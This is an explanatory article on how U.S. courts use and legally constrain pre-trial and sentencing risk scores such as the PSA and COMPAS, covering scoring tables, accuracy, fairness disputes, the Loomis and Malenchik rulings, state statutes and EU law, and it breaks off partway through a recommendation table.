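# Human control of AI risk scores in pre-trial release and other judicial decisions

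## What a risk score is and where it enters a criminal case

A risk score is a number or level that estimates how likely a person is to miss court, face a new arrest or reoffend. A risk assessment tool is the formula or model that produces the score from recorded facts. U.S. courts use these scores at several points in a criminal case, most often to help a judge decide whether a newly arrested person should go home or stay in jail until the case ends. Many courts attach a recommendation to the score, such as release or cash bail, but a judge makes the decision. People disagree about how much the score should count in that decision, who should check the score and when, and whether judges who depart from it decide better or worse.

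The tools spread quickly in the 2010s. In a 2019 survey cited in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of jurisdictions used one before trial, and nearly half had introduced one in the previous five years. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted the tools, called for their abolition, arguing that they make weak guesses drawn from the records of a racially unequal system look scientific. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin replied in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021) that judges will estimate risk with or without a tool, and that their unaided estimates are worse.

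### From booking to the first hearing

When police arrest someone in Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, jail staff book the person and record their identity and charges. The first court appearance usually follows within 24 to 36 hours, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), an evaluation of the county's risk-scoring tool. Before then, a pretrial officer prepares the score by looking up the person's history in local and state databases and filling in the tool's items, then writes a report for the judge. The county's earlier tool also required answers to three interview questions, and the interviews limited how many reports officers could finish. In June 2023 the county switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that needs no interview, so that officers could score every adult who enters the jail.

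At the hearing, the judge reviews the record, the charges and other relevant facts in a few minutes in most cases, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin. The judge's options vary from place to place. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of the PSA, choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. They can add conditions such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone. Neither option determines whether the person leaves jail. Some people pay the bail and leave, while others receive a signature bond but stay because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. Multnomah judges use the scores only to set how closely the county monitors people released on conditions, not to choose between detention and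 release.

Before trial the accused is legally innocent, so a judge may not detain them as punishment. The judge may lawfully consider only whether the accused will return to court and whether they will endanger anyone in the meantime. According to Desmarais and colleagues, state laws and bail schedules (lists that tie bail amounts to charges) mostly require judges to consider some combination of the current charge, criminal history, past missed court dates and ties to the community. A pre-trial score is therefore based mostly on information that the judge would have to consider anyway.

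Risk scores are used again after conviction, when the judge may lawfully consider more. A sentencing judge ordinarily weighs retribution and deterrence in light of the gravity of the crime, so the risk of reoffending is one consideration among several, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that judges in nine states, including Virginia and Wisconsin, received risk scores at sentencing in 2016 (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). Later, a parole board decides whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence outside prison. The chance of reoffending is usually central to that decision, alongside other factors listed in state law, commonly conduct in prison and plans for release.

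### How the PSA produces its scores

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to Severson and Ferguson's New Mexico evaluation, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The tool's nine inputs cover age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. Under the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), officers take the criminal history from the adult record.

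Each answer is worth a number of points, which can differ depending on the outcome being predicted. The full scheme is public, and the table shows it as given in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The two indented rows are variants that the publisher does not count as separate factors.

| Fact about the person | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
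|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;and the person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour (minor) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony (serious) conviction | – | 1 | – |
| &nbsp;&nbsp;Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
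| Missed court in the past two years | 2, or 4 if twice or more | 1, or 2 if twice or more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The officer, or software, adds up each column separately and uses a fixed rule to convert the first two totals into levels from 1 to 6. For missing court, 0 points gives level 1, 1 point level 2, 2 points level 3, 3 or 4 points level 4, 5 or 6 points level 5, and 7 points level 6. For a new arrest, 0 points gives level 1, 1 or 2 points level 2, 3 or 4 points level 3, 5 or 6 points level 4, 7 or 8 points level 5, and 9 to 13 points level 6. The violence column produces only a yes or a no, with a yes flagged at 4 points or more.

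Suppose police arrest a man of 21 for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction that brought no jail sentence, and one missed court date last year. He gets 4 points for risk of missing court (1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date), which puts him at level 4. He gets 7 points for risk of a new arrest (2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date), which puts him at level 5. His violence total is 2, so he gets no flag. A man of 23 with the same record would get 5 points for risk of a new arrest, which would put him at level 4.

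These levels are easy to misread as probabilities. Among the 7,077 closed cases that Lovins and Magnuson examined in Multnomah County, only 30.1% of people at level 5 out of 6 for a new arrest were arrested again before their case ended, and only 35.3% of people at level 4 for missing court missed a date. A judge usually sees the levels together with a recommendation, which comes from a separate, locally written table.

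### COMPAS and the other tools

COMPAS, the tool at the centre of most public argument about risk scores, was developed by Northpointe, a company that now trades as Equivant. The core product draws on 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, and it covers matters such as education and employment that the PSA leaves out. ProPublica reported that the company gave it the outline of the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Defendants can therefore dispute a COMPAS answer but cannot see how much it affected their score, whereas they can redo a PSA score by hand and show the effect of one wrong entry.

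COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The recidivism score estimates the chance of a new offence within two years, but Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly for decisions about release before trial, where the judge needs to know the risk during the period until the case closes. The county also received a separate score for failure to appear, which fits that decision better.

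The secret COMPAS formula may be fairly ordinary. Researchers who tried to reconstruct it found a structure close to a weighted sum, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Most deployed tools are weighted sums of a handful of facts. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. New York City's Release Assessment scores eight factors, according to *Updating the Data* (2026) by the city's Criminal Justice Agency, which refreshed the tool's underlying data in March 2026.

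Few risk tools use machine learning, in which a computer searches the data for the pattern that predicts best instead of applying a short list of fixed weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in use, a model at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. They suggest this may be partly because such models are harder to explain than a weighted sum. Studies have given mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than fixed weights, possibly because it gains most from rich data such as text or images, whereas criminal records yield a few simple variables. "AI" in this field therefore usually means a points table, at least in the courts where researchers have measured its effects.

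### How often the scores are wrong

A court that acts on a score can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person whom the court treats as risky but who would have complied if released. A false negative is a person whom the court treats as safe but who then misses court or has a new arrest. The balance between them depends on the cut-off, the level of risk at which the recommendation changes. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who would fail to comply, but also more of those who would comply. Where to set it depends on how bad one thinks each error is, which data cannot determine.

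Simple accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is a poor guide. If 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that labels everybody safe is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who reoffend. Researchers prefer measures that do not depend on a cut-off. One is calibration, which compares predicted with actual frequencies. Of the people to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 10% risk, about 10% reoffend. The other common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If all its estimates were exactly double what they should be, its AUC would be unaffected but its calibration would be very poor.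 Few validation studies report calibration.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) is the main summary for pre-trial tools. It reviews 11 studies and six tools, covering work up to December 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give its range of AUCs as 0.64 to 0.73. This means that if one released person who went on to fail is paired at random with one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the person who failed in 64 to 73 out of 100 such pairs, which is better than the 50 expected by chance. It does not mean that the tool is right about 64% to 73% of people, and it does not show how likely either person was to fail.

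Whether this counts as good depends partly on whose labels are used. The 2021 review rates the tools' validity as typically good to excellent. Northpointe's own validation study, which ProPublica quotes, describes 0.70 as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy and 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.61 to 0.64 acceptable.

Newer PSA results are at the lower end of the range or below it. In Multnomah County, the AUC was 0.633 for missed court appearances and 0.658 for new arrests, and both were below 0.60 in felony cases, where the stakes are usually highest. Severson and Ferguson found AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in 22,387 felony cases from 2017 to 2023 in Bernalillo County, New Mexico.

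The violence flag performs worst. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of flagged people had a new violent arrest, compared with 5.8% of the rest, and the AUC was 0.524. The county keeps the flag out of the judge's report. In Bernalillo, the flag performed especially poorly for Black defendants, although Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research describes the PSA as predicting well across all racial and ethnic groups. These results fit poorly with the claim by Desmarais, Monahan and Austin that pre-trial tools predict violent crime much better than chance, at least where a court reduces the prediction to yes or no.

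### What the outcome records leave out

The figures for new offences count arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. Many crimes never reach the police, and police also arrest people who have done nothing. The number of arrests in a neighbourhood depends partly on how many officers patrol it. The PSA's publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, counts an arrest by citation or summons, whereas Lovins and Magnuson counted only arrests that led to a jail booking. Studies often call this outcome "new criminal activity", but the publisher's current page, *How the PSA Works*, uses "new criminal arrest", which describes the data more accurately.

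Missed court dates are a more reliable measure than arrests because the court observes them directly. But the usual count includes only absences that led to a warrant or similar response, and some judges are more forgiving than others. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that policing and charging bias official records. They argue that a judge without a tool reads the same records, and they want researchers to test tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reports as well as arrests. Their first point is a fair reply to people who prefer unaided judges, but it does not make arrests a better measure of crime.

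A court learns how people behave on release only from those it releases, which creates another gap. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The numbers below are invented.

| Score | People | Released | New arrest among released | Detained | New arrest if the detained had gone free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 90 | 9 | 10 | unknown |
| High | 100 | 40 | 12 | 60 | unknown |

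Among the 40 released people with a high score, 12, or 30%, had a new arrest. The records don't show how many of the 60 high scorers in jail would have had one if released. Applying the same 30% to them gives 18, but the judge may have detained them for reasons missing from the database, such as a threat made in the courtroom, and then the true number could be 40. Or most of them may be in jail because they could not pay bail, and the number could be 6. The records establish only that between 12 and 72 of the 100 high scorers would have had a new arrest if the judge had released everyone. Nobody can count the false positives directly either, because they include every detained high scorer who would not have had a new arrest.

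Researchers have two partial remedies. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can compare strict judges with lenient ones, who release some of the people a strict judge would hold. They can also randomise whether the judge sees the score, as the Dane County researchers did. Ordinary validation studies use neither. Lovins and Magnuson list three rules for including a case, and none requires that the person left jail. The sample may therefore include people who stayed in jail until their case closed, who would count as successes even though they had no chance to fail. The county also recommends closer monitoring at higher levels, so if monitoring works, the highest-scoring groups look safer than they would be without it.

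### The COMPAS fairness dispute

In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores from Broward County with arrests over the following two years and found that the errors differed by race. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputed the analysis. In the same data, a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants who had one went on to reoffend. Both patterns can hold because the groups had different base rates, with about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants arrested again. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why, using the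 identity that the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m), where p is the base rate, v the share of people labelled risky who do reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels safe. If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) examines the same kind of conflict between calibration and balanced errors, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove it. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in ProPublica's dataset that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but correcting it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Because p is based on arrests, heavier policing of one group can raise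 its p, which would raise its false positive rate if v and m stayed the same.

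## Deciding how much legal weight the score carries

The law may let a judge ignore a recommendation (advisory), require reasons for departing from it (presumptive), or require the judge to follow it (binding). Almost all U.S. courts treat risk scores as advisory. Two state supreme courts developed that position in sentencing appeals, and Virginia and Illinois have since put versions of it into statute. Alaska briefly tried something close to a binding rule. EU law instead restricts decisions in which no person takes a real part.

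### One hearing under three rules

The 21-year-old shoplifting suspect in the earlier example was at level 4 for risk of missing court and level 5 for risk of a new arrest. Suppose his county's table recommends cash bail at those levels, and he cannot pay. He missed a court date last year because he was in hospital. The court's records show only the absence, but his lawyer has the discharge letter.

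If the recommendation is advisory, the judge can read the letter and release him on his signature without mentioning the score, or she can find the letter unconvincing and set bail. If the recommendation is presumptive, she can still release him, but she has to put the hospital stay on the record as her reason, and a higher court can then review whether that reason was good enough. If the recommendation is binding, she must set bail whatever the letter says, and the lawyer's only promising argument is that the officer scored the man wrongly. For example, proof that prosecutors had already dropped his other charge would take 3 points off his new-arrest total and move him from level 5 to level 3.

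A presumption based on a risk score binds a judge more tightly if she needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut it than if any reason will do. A law can also require judges to consider a score without requiring them to follow it. Kentucky, for instance, requires sentencing judges to consider risk results but leaves the sentence to them. The score's weight can also depend on whether the decision is to release or detain. A legislature might require release at low scores while leaving judges free to decide at high ones, or forbid detention based on a score alone while allowing release on that basis.

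### Malenchik: a supplement to the evidence

Anthony Malenchik was 20 when he pleaded guilty in Tippecanoe County, Indiana, to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Probation staff had scored him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire covering ten areas of life from criminal history to leisure. His total of 41 put him in the high-risk category. A second questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended. Malenchik appealed, arguing that the judge had wrongly treated the scores as a reason for a harsher sentence.

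In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), all five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence. They ruled that a score may supplement the other evidence, but that it is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and a judge may not use it to set the length of a sentence. A judge may use it to decide how the person serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment or probation conditions to order. The justices relied partly on the LSI-R manual, according to which the tool has no role in establishing the just penalty. They also noted that the officer who fills in the form makes subjective judgments, for instance about a person's attitudes, and that a judge who has heard the evidence may disagree.

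The justices wrote in the ruling that judges should consider the scores where possible, and they rejected an earlier appeals-court view that scoring models undercut individual sentencing. But their distinction between the length of a sentence and the manner of serving it is weak in practice. Suspending two years of a six-year term takes two years off the time in prison, so a score that judges may not use to lengthen the sentence itself can still affect how long someone is locked up.

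### Loomis: permitted, with limits and warnings

Wisconsin's case involved COMPAS, a tool whose developer keeps its formula secret. Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the other three charges.

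The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high on all three of the tool's risk scales. The report also cautioned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. The judge sentenced him to consecutive terms totaling six years of confinement and five of supervision.

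Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation, that the score described a group when he was entitled to an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected all three claims, but the justices attached conditions to the use of the score because of the first two.

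On accuracy, the justices reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute the 21 answers it listed, such as the number of his earlier arrests. This only partly answers the concern, because a formula can weigh correct inputs badly, and Wisconsin had not yet tested COMPAS on its own population. On individual sentencing, the justices accepted that letting the score decide the outcome would raise a due-process problem, but they saw no such problem in using it as one factor among several. They expected judges to disregard the score where it did not fit the person, and noted that the state's corrections department predicts its own staff will disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

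Loomis believed that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each person with others of the same gender. Neither side could prove its version because the formula was secret. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal-protection claim, a separate constitutional challenge to unequal treatment, so the court did not decide whether one would succeed.

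Under the ruling, a Wisconsin judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The judge may use the score to divert low-risk people from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, since a judge who finds that someone cannot live safely in the community has, in practice, usually chosen prison. The justices therefore let the score contribute to that finding but not be the determinative factor.

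They also required every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to list the limits on their use and to warn the judge that:

- the developer has withheld how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk;
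- the tool compares people with a national sample, Wisconsin has not validated it locally, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developer built it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely on" as if they meant the same thing. In her reading, a judge may weigh a COMPAS score along with everything else but may not depend on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it. She added that the court had not understood COMPAS and had got few answers from the lawyers at oral argument, yet had refused a brief from the company that made it.

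Both *Malenchik* and *Loomis* are sentencing cases, and only part of their reasoning applies to pre-trial release. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin justices thought a risk score was a poor guide to how severe a sentence should be, because punishment has purposes besides preventing crime. That objection does not apply at a bail hearing, which is mainly about risk, so there is a stronger case for giving the score weight there. The objections about secrecy, the lack of local validation and the use of group data to make predictions apply equally before trial.

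### What a warning can do

The Wisconsin justices expected the written warning to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves and to stop them from giving it too much. The facts of *Loomis* are a reason to doubt that it can, because the trial judge's copy of the report already included a caution against using the score to decide on prison, and he still cited the score when ruling out probation.

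The justices replied that the judge had given COMPAS little or no weight, relying on his statement at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. He may well have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But people often misjudge what influenced them, and this judge was defending a decision he had already made. A provisional sentence written down before he saw the scores would have been much better evidence.

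The warning is also weak because it contains no numbers. A judge who reads that some studies raise questions about minority offenders does not learn how large the disparity might be, or what to do about the Black defendant in front of her. She could reasonably discount his score heavily or not at all. Including the actual rate of new arrests at each risk level could at least keep her from reading the levels as probabilities.

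The duty to name independent factors is easy to satisfy, although it sounds stricter. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, as the justices noted, so a judge who cites a long record alongside a high score may be citing many of the same facts twice. The Indiana court had already seen this overlap and held that it was no reason to exclude a score, which is a sensible rule about what a judge may hear. But the duty to name other factors does little to limit how much the score counts, since most people with high scores have a record that could support the sentence without it.

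Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the Wisconsin court had failed to protect due process. The best argument for the warning is that, even if it has little effect on the judge, it gives defence counsel a list of objections endorsed by the state's highest court, which they can ask the judge to answer. But this requires a prepared lawyer and more time than most bail hearings allow. Justice Abrahamson's proposal is stronger because considering a score without discussing its weaknesses would be an error that an appeal court could correct. It would reverse a presumptive rule by having the judge give reasons for using the score instead of for departing from it.

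### Virginia: from "solely" to "involvement"

Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored Virginia's 2025 law on AI-based tools in criminal justice, wanted to prevent over-reliance on them, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it in a decision on release, sentencing, probation or parole. That person also had to document the output and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

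A committee of the Virginia General Assembly removed the review and the documentation within days. Its substitute required only that a tool's output not be the sole basis for a decision and that a human make the final one. Both chambers then passed a version, *HB 1642* (2025), that kept the ban on decisions made "solely on the basis" of a tool's recommendation or prediction. The governor proposed changes, and the final act, *Chapter 637* (2025), instead forbids any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) still had that wording in June 2026.

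A magistrate who reads "high risk" on a screen, looks at nothing else and orders detention has decided solely on the basis of the tool, so the earlier text would have forbidden her decision. The enacted text may allow it, because a human decision-maker was involved. The act also requires the judicial officer to make the decision, and a defence lawyer could argue that copying a screen is not making a decision. But that argument is weaker because the legislature considered a clearer prohibition and replaced it.

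The act covers more tools than its title suggests. It defines an AI-based tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates predictions or recommendations. That definition probably includes a points table like the PSA, at least where software adds up the points. The act preserves existing legal objections to using a tool's output, but creates no new right to see how the tool works.

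### Illinois: never the sole ground for detention

Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, so its judges now choose between release, usually with conditions, and detention. Under the state's detention statute, judges may not order detention based exclusively on a single factor or deny release based solely on a risk assessment tool. The statute appears in full in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3089* (2026), a bill introduced in January to change a hearing deadline.

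The ban on sole reliance matters less than it seems, because the rest of the statute already rules out detention on a score alone. Everyone starts out eligible for release. To detain someone as dangerous, prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that the person committed a listed offence, that release would pose a real and present threat on the specific facts of the case, and that no set of conditions would reduce the threat enough. A PSA level proves none of these. A judge who orders detention must also explain in writing why less restrictive conditions would not work. But the statute does not stop a high score from convincing a judge who is undecided on the facts, because the score would then be the deciding factor but not the sole basis for detention.

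Illinois gives scores a larger role in setting the terms of release. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, a judge may use a regularly validated tool to help choose conditions. The defence must then receive the tool's information and scoring system, and may challenge its validity with evidence. Loomis had no such right. A separate section, *Statewide risk-assessment tool*, allows but does not require the state's Supreme Court to establish one tool for all courts. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, pretrial services staff use the PSA to guide judges, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), which campaigned against cash bail.

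The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require judges to explain in writing why they refused to detain someone, as they already must when they order detention. The state would also collect each judge's name and the number of detention petitions that judge grants and denies. Neither change would alter the formal weight of a score, but a judge who must defend a release in writing, under her own name, might be more reluctant to release someone with a high score.

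### Alaska: release by table

Alaska went furthest towards a binding rule. Senate Bill 91, a broad criminal justice reform passed in 2016, included a pre-trial system that took effect in January 2018. Judges had to use a tool that scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing another crime, and the score and the charge together determined the options for release. An Alaska Legislature summary lists separate tables for misdemeanours, the lowest class of felony, drink-driving, failure to appear and all other crimes. If the state had not produced a risk report, the judge had to release the person on the least restrictive conditions possible.

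Accounts differ on how far the score bound the judge. John Skidmore, who directed criminal prosecutions for the state, said that only Alaska had let a risk tool "absolutely" control a judge's discretion (KTOO, *Judges regain discretion in setting cash bail for many misdemeanors*, 2018). Other accounts suggest that he overstated it. Senator John Coghill, who defended the system, pointed out that mandatory release did not apply to people charged with felonies, sex offences or drink-driving, or to people who had broken release conditions before (Alaska Public Media, *Senate votes to end mandatory release of low and moderate risk defendants*, 2018). The Juneau Empire's *Goodbye bail* added that lawyers could still argue for or against particular conditions. The rule therefore came close to requiring judges to release people with low and moderate scores on lesser charges. Much of the reasoning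 in *Loomis* would not apply to such a rule, because a score that compels release does not deprive anyone of liberty.

Coghill argued that automatic release in easy cases let judges concentrate on the people who most needed their attention, but most of his colleagues disagreed. In May 2018, about four months after mandatory release began, the state Senate voted to end it, and by July judges had regained discretion over cash bail for many misdemeanours. In 2019 the legislature passed House Bill 49, which repealed and replaced most of Senate Bill 91, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Senate votes to repeal and replace most of SB 91* (2019). The score remained in use as advice, and under the Alaska Legislature's *2022 Alaska Statutes* (2022), a pretrial officer makes a recommendation to the court and must take the person's risk rating into account.

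The repeal is good evidence that a binding rule is hard to sustain politically, but weak evidence that this one released the wrong people. Critics blamed Senate Bill 91 for a rise in property crime, but the law had also lowered punishments for nonviolent offences and changed parole, and it had passed well before the release tables came into use, so their criticism doesn't isolate the effect of the tables. When someone commits a crime after release, the public can blame the judge if the release was the judge's choice, but a binding rule shifts the blame to the legislators who voted for it.

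### Article 11 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decisions have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. EU or national law may authorise exceptions, but only with safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention. The article also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, in these decisions and bans profiling that leads to discrimination on such grounds.

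Jailing someone before trial clearly has an adverse legal effect, so the harder question is whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. An ordinary advisory score seems to fall outside the article, because a judge makes the decision. A binding score may fall within it, even if a judge signs the order. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains a parallel rule. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data-protection authorities, advised in its guidelines on that rule that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A judge who has to follow the score lacks that authority. By this standard, a binding score would need a law authorising it and a way for the accused to reach someone who could overrule it.

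In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further in a credit-scoring case (C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

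The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score already had a significant effect on the applicant. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

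The GDPR does not apply when authorities process data for criminal justice, so the ruling does not directly govern criminal courts. But Article 11 uses nearly the same key phrase as Article 22, and the two laws define profiling in the same way. In *Loomis*, too, a private company calculated the score, kept the weights secret and passed the result to a decision-maker who could not explain it. If judges in a European court almost always followed such a score, there would be a strong argument that the score was the real decision.

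The argument would be weaker in most courtrooms. A lender can refuse a loan without hearing from the applicant, but a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be reversed on appeal. If court staff work out the score from a published table, anyone can explain it, which mostly closes the gap in protection. An accused person who won the argument would also gain less than a loan applicant would. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Directive's article on access to data has no equivalent, although its preamble mentions an explanation. Data-protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the accused would probably have to raise the point in the criminal case itself. The EU AI Act, which regulates the tools themselves, applies separately.

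The SCHUFA reasoning therefore applies best to courts that follow a score nearly every time, and hardly at all to courts where judges regularly depart from it, which makes the override rate legally relevant. The Wisconsin justices accepted one judge's account of what he would have done without the score. Under the SCHUFA approach, a court would look at what decision-makers do across many cases, which is harder to dismiss than a single account.

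### Is advice enough?

One argument for keeping scores advisory is that each person is entitled to an individual decision. This argument is sound where it protects the right to be heard. If a binding rule fixes the result before the lawyers speak, the hearing cannot change it, however accurate the score is. The argument is weaker as an objection that scores only describe how similar people behaved, because judges also reason from groups. A judge who thinks a man will miss court because he has missed it before is generalising from other defendants she has seen or heard about, usually without counting them. The Wisconsin justices made a similar point when they warned against leaving such decisions to intuition.

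A second reason is that someone should be accountable for sending a person to jail, and a formula cannot be. This is a strong objection to a secret binding tool but a weaker one to a presumption. Purely advisory rules often let a judge follow or ignore the score without explanation, which leaves an appeal court little to examine. Under a presumptive rule, the judge must give a written reason for every departure. Legislators who enact a binding public table are also accountable for it, as Alaska's legislators found.

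The best argument for making the score advisory is that judges have information the tool lacks, such as a hospital letter or a threat made in the courtroom. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, so any fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. But judges may also react to facts that predict nothing, such as a sullen manner. Field studies are needed to find out whether judges improve on the score when they depart from it. A presumptive rule can be adopted before then, because the judge can still act on the letter as long as she says that she did.

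People who want scores to count for more usually argue first that two people with the same record and charge should not get different results because they saw different judges. Burns, in a law-review note on the end of cash bail in Illinois, argues that the state should require judges to use risk tools, though he also wants to give judges more discretion. But a consistent rule can still treat people badly. In the earlier example, being 21 instead of 23 raised a man's new-arrest score by one level. If a binding cut-off fell between those two levels, the two-year age difference would decide whether he was released. Cut-offs are also set locally, so binding judges within a county would not reduce differences between counties.

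The other argument for giving the score more weight is that advice changes little if judges take it only when they already agree. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge and a tool would disagree in 30 of 100 cases, and that the judge follows the tool in 5 of those. The tool then changes 5 outcomes, whereas a binding rule would change all 30. But the binding rule helps only if the tool is right more often than the judge in those 30 cases, and a good overall record does not show that it is. These are the cases where the judge is most likely to know something the tool does not, but also where the tool could reveal her mistakes.

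## Turning a probability into a recommendation

For the PSA, local officials draw up the table that turns scores into recommendations, which a judge can then follow or depart from. In drawing up the table, the officials decide how much risk the court will accept, and they do so before a judge hears any of the cases it will affect.

### The Decision-Making Framework

The PSA's original table was called the Decision-Making Framework. Its main part is a grid that combines the level for missing court with the level for a new arrest. The grid below rearranges the one in Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018). ROR is release on one's own recognizance, which means the defendant promises to return and is released without conditions. PRL1 to PRL5 are levels of supervised release, starting with one phone contact a month and court reminders. Dashes mark combinations that the scoring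 rules make impossible.

| Level for a new arrest | Missing court: level 1 | Missing court: level 2 | Missing court: level 3 | Missing court: level 4 | Missing court: level 5 | Missing court: level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | ROR | ROR | – | – | – | – |
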